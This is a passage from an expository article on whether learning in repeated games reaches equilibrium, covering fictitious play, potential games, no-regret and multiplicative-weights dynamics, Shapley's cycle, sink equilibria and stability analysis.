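These games are contrived, and Karlin's rate does hold in some simpler families. But Daskalakis and Pan point out that researchers had considered fictitious play a convincing explanation of why people would play equilibria in zero-sum games. That explanation is poor because reaching an equilibrium may take more rounds than anyone will play. Fudenberg and Levine likewise say that the speed of learning deserves much more attention.

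### Why improvement has to stop in a potential game

In some games that are not zero-sum, even cruder learning reaches an equilibrium. Suppose six commuters choose between a main road, where the trip takes 10 minutes per car on the road, and a side road, where it takes 15 minutes plus 5 per car. All six start on the main road, and drivers switch one at a time if switching saves them time.

| | Main road | Side road | Time of the driver who moved | Running sum |
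|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 cars, 60 min | empty | – | 210 |
| Step 1 | 5 cars, 50 min | 1 car, 20 min | 60 → 20 | 170 |
| Step 2 | 4 cars, 40 min | 2 cars, 25 min | 50 → 25 | 145 |
| Step 3 | 3 cars, 30 min | 3 cars, 30 min | 40 → 30 | 135 |

After the third step, a driver who switched to the side road would take 35 minutes and one who switched to the main road would take 40, so this is a strict equilibrium.

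Each road's total is its travel time with one car, plus its travel time with two cars, and so on up to the number of cars now on it. The running sum is the two roads' totals added together. When a driver switches roads, the sum loses the last term for the old road, which is the driver's old time, and gains a term for the new road, which is the driver's new time. The sum therefore falls by exactly as much as the driver saves, even though the move in step 2 slows down the driver already on the side road.

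A game with a function like this is a potential game. (By convention the potential rises with each improvement, so here it is minus the sum.) Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in the 1990s. In a finite potential game, players who make one improvement at a time must end at an equilibrium in pure strategies. Each improvement raises the potential, so play can never return to an earlier combination of actions. Because there are finitely many combinations, the improvements must eventually stop, and at that point no player can gain by changing alone. Unlike Nash's proof, this one also shows how players can reach an equilibrium. It does not determine which one they reach, since any three of the six drivers could end up on the side road.

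The condition that players move one at a time is important. If all six drivers react at once to the empty side road, each will take 45 minutes on it. The next day they will all return to the empty main road, and they will keep switching back and forth forever.

Monderer and Shapley proved that fictitious play converges in potential games even when players move at the same time, but only the players' average play over time has to converge. Suppose that, of the two drivers on the narrow road, Row starts on the left and Column on the right, and each returns to that side when indifferent. Each then switches to the other's previous side, and they collide in every round. Both use each side half the time, as in the equilibrium in which they toss coins, but in that equilibrium they would collide only half the time.

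Small changes to the learning rule can remove such problems. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, show that rules like fictitious play fail to converge in certain coordination games, but that players who gradually forget the past and occasionally make random errors coordinate in the long run. According to Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown's own version differed from the modern one in when players update their beliefs, and Brown's timing makes convergence easy to prove in a large class of potential games. The modern version may also converge slowly. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), a paper on a variant of fictitious play, cites an exponential worst-case rate for potential games.

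### Low regret

Players can also learn without forming any belief about the opponent. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned, on average per round, by playing the best single action throughout. Simple rules keep regret low whatever the opponent does. In the multiplicative weights rule, a player gives every action a weight and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by (1 + δ) to the power of the payoff that action would have earned, where δ is a small number. *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, describes the rule as extraordinarily successful in theory and practice.

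In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their time-average play is close to an equilibrium.

1. Since Row's regret is at most ε, no single action would have earned Row more than u + ε per round against Column's actual play. Average payoffs are linear in Column's probabilities, so no action earns Row more than u + ε against Column's time-average strategy.
2. Since Column's regret is at most ε, no single action would have reduced Column's payments below u − ε per round. So Row's time-average strategy earns at least u − ε against anything Column might do, including Column's own time-average strategy.
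3. If both use their time-average strategies, Row therefore earns at least u − ε and could earn at most u + ε by deviating, a gain of at most 2ε. The same reasoning applies to Column.

Time-average play is thus an approximate equilibrium. Simple rules can make ε as small as one likes, so this also proves the minimax theorem without a fixed-point theorem.

The argument relies on Row's earnings and Column's payments being the same number u, so it fails in other games. Suppose Row and Column want to have lunch together. If both go to the café, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If both go to the canteen, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. By alternating together between the two places, each averages 1.5. Neither has any regret, since always going to their favourite place would have earned them only 1. But their time-average strategies, which are to go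 to each place half the time, are not an equilibrium. If they chose independently with those probabilities, Row would average 0.75 and could get 1 by always going to the café.

Low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium in every game. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept following the distribution. It allows the players' actions to be correlated. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium is stricter, because a player who learns their assigned action must still want to take it. A traffic light is the usual example, since a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to have green and prefers to stop. A Nash equilibrium is stricter still, because the players must also choose independently.

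Coarse correlated equilibrium can be a very weak condition. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors show the same hand as each other in every round and move through the three hands in order. Every round is a draw. Neither player has any regret, since a fixed hand would have won, lost and drawn equally often, yet either could have won any round by showing the next hand in the sequence. Now suppose a draw pays both players 0.3, a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1, and each hand also has a wasteful version that always earns 0.1 less. If the players repeat the same sequence with wasteful hands, each earns 0.2 per round, while a fixed ordinary hand would have averaged only 0.1. They have no regret, although every action they take is strictly dominated and therefore not rationalizable. Players following the multiplicative weights rule would abandon the wasteful hands, but low regret alone doesn't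 guarantee that.

### Markets and auctions

The theorems about learning do not cover most of the games that economists study, but learning often seems to lead to equilibrium in them anyway. One example is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and bidders know only what the item is worth to themselves. A strategy is a rule that turns a value into a bid. If two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium.

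Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, report that learning algorithms had found equilibria in a wide variety of auctions without a known explanation. They tested the two best-known conditions that would explain it. Monotonicity fails in both first-price auctions and second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The Minty condition requires roughly that learners never adjust in a direction that leads away from the equilibrium. It fails in first-price auctions but holds in second-price auctions, which guarantees that certain algorithms converge there.

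For first-price auctions, researchers proved a conditional result much like Nash's: if a learner that follows its payoff gradient converges to a rule in which bids rise steadily with value, that rule is the equilibrium. They then simulated bidders with simple two-part rules. The bidders reached the equilibrium from every starting point, although some temporarily moved away from it. Researchers therefore observe convergence in simulations of these auctions but can't yet fully explain it.

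In ordinary markets, whether people reach equilibrium can depend on how much of the past they take into account. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger in which five suppliers chose how much to produce and the equilibrium price was 65. Suppliers who expected yesterday's price to continue would produce nothing after a low price, which would drive the price up to 100, and then they would produce too much. In the experiment, the price converged rather quickly to about 65. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that suppliers who average just the last two prices would converge at about the same speed.

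### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play never converges, even on average. van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, describe it as a game in which one player wants to copy the other, who wants to stay one action ahead. With payoffs equivalent to those that Daskalakis and colleagues use, it looks like this:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
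|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: C | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and earns 1 on average. If they start with Row at A and Column at B, Row moves to B to copy Column, Column moves to C, Row follows, Column moves to A, and they keep cycling through the six cells where one player earns 2 and the other earns 1.

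The order of moves resembles that in matching pennies, but the runs lengthen much faster. If a player switches as soon as another action is equally good, the runs last 1, 2, 6, 15, 39, 99, 252 and 642 rounds. Each time Column chooses B, B's lead over C in Row's calculations grows by 2. When Column moves on to C, that lead shrinks by only 1 per round, so Row takes at least twice as long to follow. In matching pennies, a lead shrinks as fast as it grows. Since each run is about two and a half times as long as the previous one, the latest run always makes up about 60% of all the rounds played, and the averages never settle. After 414 rounds Row has chosen A 85% of the time, but after 1,056 rounds A's share has fallen to 33% and B's has risen to 62%.

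The same failure occurs from other starting points and with another learning rule. Berger describes the cycle as asymptotically stable, meaning that play returns to it after any small enough disturbance. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that players who use multiplicative weights in this game also fail to reach the equilibrium, except from special starting points, and that their time-average play moves away from it exponentially fast.

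The players have little reason to mind the cycle, because in every round one of them earns 2 and the other earns 1, so neither ever earns less than the equilibrium average. But anyone who used the equilibrium to predict how often they choose each action would be badly wrong.

Human players may be less regular than these rules. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment designed to test Shapley's finding, in which pairs of people repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games. Learning theory predicted that the equilibrium would be unstable in one of the games. The players' choices showed strong cycles, but average play stayed close to equilibrium in both games.

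### Whether Bayesian players can learn to predict each other

The learners so far are naive. They either treat the opponent as a fixed distribution or ignore the opponent altogether. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered more sophisticated players, who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the opponent might follow over the whole repeated game, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always chooses the best plan given their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other, and so come to play an equilibrium of the repeated game, if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using.

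A small initial probability on the truth is enough because it limits how wrong a player can be in the long run. A player who initially gives the truth one chance in a million must give every sequence of events at least a millionth of its true probability. If the player's forecasts stayed wrong, the probability they gave to what actually happened would eventually fall below that minimum.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about a slight variation on matching pennies, in which the players compete for treats instead of money. B buys A an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a drink or a bag of chips. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each treat.

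Suppose first that each player cares only about the next round. A player randomises only when indifferent between heads and tails, and B is indifferent only if B's tastes satisfy an exact equation involving B's forecast of A. Only finitely many histories can have occurred by any given round, so B can hold only finitely many forecasts, and the chance that B's tastes fit one of them exactly is zero. The same is true of A, so both players choose heads or tails with certainty in every round. If both forecast well, each would know roughly what the other was about to do, and one of them would switch. So in every round, at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

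Foster and Young extended this to players who care about the future, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from what they observe. Their result covers any zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, once each payoff is changed by a small random amount that only the player receiving it knows. With probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

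The two theorems are consistent because Foster and Young's games lack the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs to guarantee learning. John Nachbar had already argued that this condition is hard to satisfy, and the example with the treats shows why. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best response to such a belief is almost always to show one side for certain, but that side changes as the game goes on. So neither player is doing what the other considers possible. Kalai and Lehrer assume that each player's beliefs leave room for what the other will actually do, but when tastes are private and can vary continuously, the players' best responses undermine that assumption.

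The result depends on players optimising exactly, so that even a minute difference in payoff makes them choose the better action with certainty. Fudenberg and Levine find this implausible as a description of people, and favour models in which players choose somewhat randomly between actions that are nearly equally good. The result also concerns what players can predict about each other. Foster and Young accept that an outside observer may still see average behaviour approach an equilibrium, as it does when players use fictitious play in matching pennies. That may be enough for an economist who wants to know how often people show heads, but it is little help to a player choosing a side in the next round.

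## The view that the path of play, not the equilibrium, is the prediction

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), the computer scientists Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed treating a game as an experiment in which learners play and the outcome is whatever behavior they keep returning to, even after small disturbances. That outcome can be a single point, a cycle, or chaotic motion that never repeats. When a learning rule fails to reach an equilibrium, they attributed the failure to the equilibrium concept, whereas game theorists have usually attributed it to the rule.

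On this view, the game between two drivers on a narrow road has two outcomes, both keeping left and both keeping right. The equilibrium in which they toss coins is not an outcome, because learners following the replicator dynamic reach it only from starting points on a line. The slightest push off that line leads them to one of the two outcomes. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is one of infinitely many outcomes.

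### Circling in matching pennies

Let x be the probability that Row shows heads and y the probability that Column does. Heads earns Row 2y − 1 on average, and Row's mixture as a whole earns (2x − 1)(2y − 1). Under the replicator dynamic, x grows at a rate equal to x times the difference between the two. The same reasoning applies to Column with the signs reversed, which gives

rate of change of x = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

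rate of change of y = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

So Row moves towards heads whenever Column favours heads, and Column moves away from heads whenever Row favours heads.

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant during play, because the proportional growth rate of x(1 − x) is 2(2y − 1)(1 − 2x), that of y(1 − y) is 2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y), and the two add up to zero. The product is highest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and falls to zero at the edges of the square of possible strategies. Each curve of constant product between these extremes is a closed loop around the equilibrium, and play stays on the loop where it starts.

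Suppose the players start at (0.8, 0.5), where the product is 0.04. Column drifts towards tails because Row favours heads, Row then follows, and play passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before it returns to (0.8, 0.5). Row's average payoff swings between 0.2 and −0.2 along this loop. Someone who knew the players' position on the loop could predict which player was about to win more often, whereas neither player has an edge in equilibrium.

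Time-average play still converges to the equilibrium, although current play never comes closer to it than it was at the start. The logarithm of Row's odds of heads, x/(1 − x), changes at the rate 2(2y − 1). After a full loop the odds return to their starting value, so 2y − 1 has averaged zero and y has averaged one half. By the same argument, x also averages one half.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that this is typical of zero-sum games. It covers a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader", in which a player picks the mixture that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty for lopsidedness. The replicator dynamic is one of these rules. If some equilibrium uses every action, then almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof shows that a set of starting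 points keeps its volume as the learners move, if one measures their positions by accumulated payoff differences. A conserved quantity like the product above also confines the set to a bounded region, so it must eventually overlap the place where it began.

If no equilibrium uses every action, learners stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies.

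Relying on averages also has practical drawbacks. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that a researcher can average over a long record of an evolving population, but long records take a lot of resources to collect, and the average doesn't describe the population at any particular time.

### Why fixed steps spiral outwards

The replicator dynamic assumes continuous adjustment. The multiplicative weights rule is its step-by-step version, and δ sets the step size. Each step goes straight in the loop's direction at that point, so it ends slightly outside the loop, which curves. The next step starts from a larger loop and ends outside that one too.

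Near the equilibrium, it is easy to calculate how fast this happens. Let u and v be the amounts by which x and y exceed one half, and let η be the natural logarithm of 1 + δ. One round changes (u, v) to approximately (u + ηv, v − ηu), which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². Nash's map follows the same formula with η equal to 1. If δ is 0.1, the distance doubles about every 150 rounds.

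In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that play under multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. This happens even with small steps, and the result extends to players with different step sizes, to steps that shrink over time, and to other rules in the same family. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) contains a similar result for almost all zero-sum games, although rock, paper, scissors fails one of its assumptions. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that actual play under a randomised version of the rule concentrates near pure strategies. In matching pennies, each player therefore goes through long spells of being almost certain to show one particular side, whereas in equilibrium each side is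 shown half the time.

Bailey and Piliouras conclude that ordinary learning from payoffs does not lead players to equilibrium in zero-sum games, so if equilibria do predict behaviour in these games, players must be using rules specially suited to finding them.

### Rules that make current play converge

One such rule is optimistic multiplicative weights, in which players count the latest round's payoffs twice and subtract those of the round before, in effect treating the latest round as a forecast of the next. This turns each step slightly inwards. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, it multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − η² per round, so with the same δ the distance halves about every 150 rounds instead of doubling. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that current play under this rule converges in two-player zero-sum games if the equilibrium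 is unique and the steps are small.

Regularised methods add a small reward for mixing, which makes play settle, but slightly away from the true equilibrium. Players must then either fit the size of the reward to the number of rounds or reduce it gradually and converge more slowly.

These results show that learners in zero-sum games need not cycle, but they depend on strong assumptions. Both players have to use a suitable rule. In the standard version, each player also sees what every action would have earned against the opponent's exact probabilities, which is far more than a person learns from seeing one coin.

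Convergence can also be very slow. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show why. Row pays Column the number in the cell.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Row: bottom | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Row chooses bottom about 1% of the time and Column chooses left just under half the time. Column favours right at first, so Row builds up a long record of top doing better. When Column drifts back towards left, top still looks better on that record, so Row barely reacts and Column overshoots the equilibrium. Changing 0.51 to 0.501 makes the delay about ten times as long, so no single guarantee of speed holds for all two-by-two games. A gradient-based optimistic rule, under which old payoffs lose influence faster, doesn't have this problem.

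*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the delay to play near the boundary, where each round brings the players only slightly closer to equilibrium. It proves that the time needed can grow exponentially as the rarest action in the equilibrium becomes rarer. In some games, current play stays far from the equilibrium strategies for many rounds in a row. When each player has only two actions, however, there is always some round in which neither could gain much by deviating. Play can therefore be an approximate equilibrium without resembling the exact one, which matters for predicting actions rather than payoffs.

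Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way to avoid the slow cases. Each player runs the optimistic rule in the background but plays the running average of that rule's choices. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, each player can work out from successive rounds what the other's background rule chose. After T rounds, the gain from deviating is at most proportional to 1/T. This is a good method for computing equilibria, but current play converges because players deliberately play their averages, and nothing suggests that untrained people do that.

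Learning a mixed equilibrium is harder if players see only their own payoffs. As Column approaches the equilibrium, Row's actions earn nearly the same, so Row's payoffs contain less information about how Row should mix. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that, as a result, current play can't be guaranteed to converge faster than 1/T^¼ over T rounds, though average play can reach 1/√T. The first methods to reach the 1/T^¼ limit needed either coordination between the players or a number of rounds chosen in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) addresses these shortcomings.

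Seeing the opponent's actions helps a great deal. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports a rate of 1/√T for current play in that case, and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the way the guarantee depends on the number of actions, to nearly the best possible. The differences are large in practice:

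| What each player sees | Guaranteed rate for current play | Extra rounds for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What every action would have earned | 1/T | 10 times as many |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| Own payoff only | 1/T^¼ | 10,000 times as many |

The table leaves out faster rates that depend on the particular game. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes the best attainable rate as not yet fully understood, even for zero-sum games.

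Optimistic rules also approach equilibrium in some games that aren't zero-sum. A game is harmonic if, in every cell of the table, the gains and losses from every switch that any player could make alone add up to zero, after weighting the actions suitably. Matching pennies is harmonic because in each cell the winner would lose 2 by switching and the loser would gain 2. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that optimistic rules approach an equilibrium exponentially fast in harmonic games, even with many players and many equilibria, if the steps are small and the game meets a mild technical condition. They also showed that the ordinary rules move away from equilibrium in a large subclass of these games.

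These results partly support Papadimitriou and Piliouras's view and partly count against it. In matching pennies, learners circle the equilibrium under the replicator dynamic, spiral outwards under multiplicative weights and spiral inwards under the optimistic version of multiplicative weights. Nobody can predict the path from the payoff table alone, so they are right that one has to study the dynamics. But this also means that the game has no single "meaning" until someone specifies how the players learn.

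### Chain recurrence and sink equilibria

Papadimitriou and Piliouras looked for a description of outcomes less sensitive to such details. In games with two players and two actions each, play under a smooth dynamic ends up, roughly speaking, at a point or on a cycle. With more players or actions, play can be chaotic, and its path may be impossible to describe precisely.

Their solution uses a looser notion of returning. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with occasional nudges, however small those nudges must be. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, compare this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to convince its user that the system is on a cycle. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, every point is chain recurrent, and tiny nudges can move play from any loop to any other, so all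 the loops belong to one component.

In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved that every dynamic of this general kind leads to its chain recurrent points. There is always a function that falls along the path of play until it reaches these points and is constant within each component of them. A similar function guarantees convergence in a potential game, but here play may end in a region rather than at a point. The natural candidates for outcomes are the components that small nudges cannot make play leave.

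These regions are difficult to compute, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed a simpler substitute. An arrow runs from one cell of the payoff table to another whenever a single player would gain by switching strategies to move play there. A sink equilibrium is a set of cells in which every cell can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the set. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with only one cell. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a computer can find them all quickly from the payoff table.

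Consider matching pennies with the extra option of staying out:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails | Column: out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row: tails | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

No arrow leaves the cell where both stay out, so it is a sink equilibrium. The four cells where both play form another. Whoever earns 1 there can get 3 by turning over the coin, but neither player will switch to staying out, because staying out alone earns nothing. From any other cell, arrows lead to both sinks.

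The game has three Nash equilibria: both players stay out, both toss fair coins, or each stays out two-thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The sink equilibria rule out the third as a lasting outcome. They also indicate that players who keep playing will tend to cycle through the four cells in a fixed order, whereas in the coin-toss equilibrium they choose independently.

In Shapley's three-by-three game, the only sink equilibrium is the six-cell cycle from the previous section. The cycle avoids the cells where both players earn nothing, while under the Nash equilibrium a third of all rounds would end in those cells. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) proved in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that this cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, meaning a smallest possible set to which all nearby play converges.

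Researchers had hoped that attractors and sink equilibria would match one to one. Every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that an attractor can contain two. This can happen because each arrow represents a change by one player, while learners all adjust at once. Suppose three players each have two actions, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of them choose the second action, and nothing otherwise. If all start with the first action, one player gains by switching, and then nobody wants to move, so no sequence of arrows leads from that start to the cell where all three choose the second action. But if all three choose the second action with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic changes w at the rate w(1 − w)(2w − 1)², which is never negative. From a small positive w, they drift together to one half, and a tiny upward nudge there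 sends them on to 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou placed this game inside a larger one, where the drift connects two separate sink equilibria.

The match does hold for two-player games that pass a test on the two-by-two blocks of their payoff tables, including zero-sum games, potential games and Shapley's game. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that in any game, multiplicative weights with small random errors and occasional experiments ends up in a sink equilibrium with probability 1.

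But a sink equilibrium is a less precise prediction than a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies it consists of all four cells, so it rules out no outcome. A sink equilibrium also doesn't determine how often each cell occurs. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggest assigning probabilities to the arrows, but there are several reasonable ways to do this, and the right one may depend on how the players learn.

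### How often learning fails to settle

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) tested how common cycles are by generating payoff tables for two players at random. They looked for best-reply cycles, in which players who always switch to the best reply to each other's last action repeat the same sequence of actions forever. These cycles predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge. They became dominant as games grew more complicated and more competitive, and the researchers concluded that equilibrium is typically an unrealistic assumption in such games.

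A simple calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose all payoffs are independent random draws, each player has n actions, and the players take turns to make best replies. Whenever a player responds to an action that hasn't come up before, the best reply is equally likely to be any of the n actions. If it is the one the player is already using, they have reached a pure equilibrium. If it is one the player used earlier and abandoned, they have entered a cycle. Otherwise they carry on. Adding up the probabilities gives:

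| Actions per player | Play ends at an equilibrium | Play ends in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |

Competition makes cycles much more common. A random zero-sum game with two actions per player has a one-in-three chance of having no pure equilibrium. With ten actions each, only about one game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium, and best replies cycle in all the others.

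The speed of learning also matters, as the smallest games show. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) used a learning model that includes fictitious play and simple best replies as special cases. There are 16 ways to order the payoffs that each player compares. In 12 of them, at least one player has an action that is always better, and fast learners settle close to the only equilibrium. In two others, which are coordination games or their mirror image, they settle at one of the pure equilibria. In the remaining two, which resemble matching pennies, their play commonly cycles or even becomes chaotic.

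Players who forget quickly or hardly respond to payoffs settle near an even mixture of their actions, whatever the game. This mixture may be far from any equilibrium, so stable behaviour is not necessarily an equilibrium.

One objection is that players would notice a cycle and profit from predicting their opponent's next move, which should break the pattern. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that forecasting takes effort and that several players trying to outguess each other can produce complicated dynamics of their own. They suggest testing for cycles by checking whether each player's choices are correlated from one round to the next, as they should be if players are cycling but should not be in a mixed equilibrium.

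### Real games are not random draws

In a random payoff table, the profit from bidding £10 is unrelated to the profit from bidding £11. Payoffs in real auctions and markets are much more orderly, so the frequency of cycles in random games may reveal little about them. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer raise this possibility themselves, and say that if real games have no cycles, it would be interesting to know why.

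One possible reason is that many real games are close to potential games. Measuring how close starts with how much a player gains or loses by each change that player can make alone. These numbers add up to zero around any closed loop of cells in the payoff table if the game is a potential game, and at each cell if it is a harmonic game (in its simplest form, with equal weights). Ozan Candogan and colleagues proved in 2011 that the numbers for any finite game split in exactly one way into a potential part and a harmonic part.

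*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci and colleagues, 2025) defines a game's potentialness as the size of its potential part divided by the sum of the sizes of its potential and harmonic parts. Each part's size is the square root of its sum of squares. Suppose that in a two-by-two game the gains around the loop of four cells are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The harmonic part is their average, 2 at every step, and the potential part is the remainder, which is −1, −1, −1 and 3. The harmonic part has size 4 and the potential part about 3.5, so the potentialness is 0.46. Matching pennies scores 0, the advertising game scores 1, and a version of Shapley's game scores 0.36.

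Bichler, Legacci and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of player and action counts, then ran a form of multiplicative weights with slowly shrinking steps on the games that had a strict equilibrium. The algorithm rarely converged where potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly converged where it was above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as the games got larger, which fits the finding that cycles become dominant in complicated games. About 63% of large random games still have a pure equilibrium, so learners often fail to converge even when one exists.

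The same researchers also studied auctions and contests in which the bidders know each other's values. All-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, had much lower potentialness than first-price auctions, second-price auctions, and contests in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to their spending. Learning converged in all of these except the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium. This pattern covers only a handful of games and isn't a proof, but it helps explain why learning algorithms find equilibria in first-price auctions.

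Small changes to the rules or to what players know can also matter more than the type of market. If bidders in an all-pay auction know only their own values, the game can have a pure equilibrium that simple learning algorithms can find.

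## Which equilibria survive small disturbances

Players make mistakes, newcomers arrive and payoffs shift a little, so play will rarely be exactly at an equilibrium. Predicting an equilibrium therefore requires knowing what happens near it, which existence theorems don't cover. Some equilibria are like a pencil balanced on its tip, because under ordinary learning even a tiny disturbance drives play away from them. Some games have no equilibrium to which ordinary learners return after a disturbance.

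### Staying close and coming back

An equilibrium is stable under a learning dynamic if play that starts near it stays near it. More exactly, for any distance, however small, play stays within that distance of the equilibrium forever if it starts close enough. An equilibrium is attracting if play converges to it from every nearby starting point. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and attracting.

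In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, the equilibrium is stable but not attracting, because a small push moves play onto a small loop around it and play stays on that loop. For the two drivers, tossing coins is neither stable nor attracting, and both keeping left is asymptotically stable.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Under the replicator dynamic, a resting point is a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that play stays close to it after small disturbances. Any point to which play converges after starting with every action in use is also a Nash equilibrium. Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. But a prediction based on an existence theorem requires every Nash equilibrium to be stable, which is not true in general.

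### The two-by-two test

Consider any game with two players, Row and Column, who have two actions each, and an equilibrium where both players mix. Let u and v be the small amounts by which Row's and Column's probabilities of their first actions exceed the equilibrium values. Row's two actions earn the same at the equilibrium, and payoffs are linear in Column's probability, so Row's first action earns av more than the second, for some constant a. Likewise, Column's first action earns bu more than the second, for some constant b.

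Suppose Row players and Column players come from two separate populations. Under the replicator dynamic, Row's probability x changes at the rate x(1 − x)av. Close to the equilibrium x(1 − x) hardly varies, so u changes at the rate Av, where A is a times the equilibrium value of x(1 − x). Column's probability works the same way, which gives this matrix:

| | Effect of u | Effect of v |
|---|---|---|
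| Rate of change of u | 0 | A |
| Rate of change of v | B | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero because the difference between Row's two payoffs depends on what Column does, not on how often Row uses each action.

The eigenvalues of the matrix are the rates at which disturbances in certain directions grow or shrink. An eigenvalue λ satisfies λu = Av and λv = Bu, so λ² = AB, and the two eigenvalues are ±√(AB).

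- If AB is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, and the equilibrium is a saddle. This happens in coordination games. For the drivers, A and B are both ½, so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. If both drivers lean slightly towards the left, the disturbance grows. If they lean equally in opposite directions, it shrinks. Almost any disturbance contains some of the growing kind, so play leaves.
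- If AB is negative, the eigenvalues are imaginary and play rotates around the equilibrium, which is called a centre. In matching pennies A is 1 and B is −1, so a small loop takes about 6.3 units of time.

Both kinds of disturbance would shrink only if both eigenvalues were negative, and they never are. Imaginary eigenvalues alone don't determine whether a disturbance shrinks or grows, because the small terms left out of the matrix could still push play slowly inwards or outwards. In matching pennies, play follows closed loops, so these terms push it neither inwards nor outwards.

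### Only strict equilibria attract play

With more players or actions, the matrix is larger, but its diagonal blocks are still zero. So and Ma (2025) explain in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* that the eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so if some disturbances shrink, others must grow. The remaining case, where all the eigenvalues are imaginary, needs a different argument.

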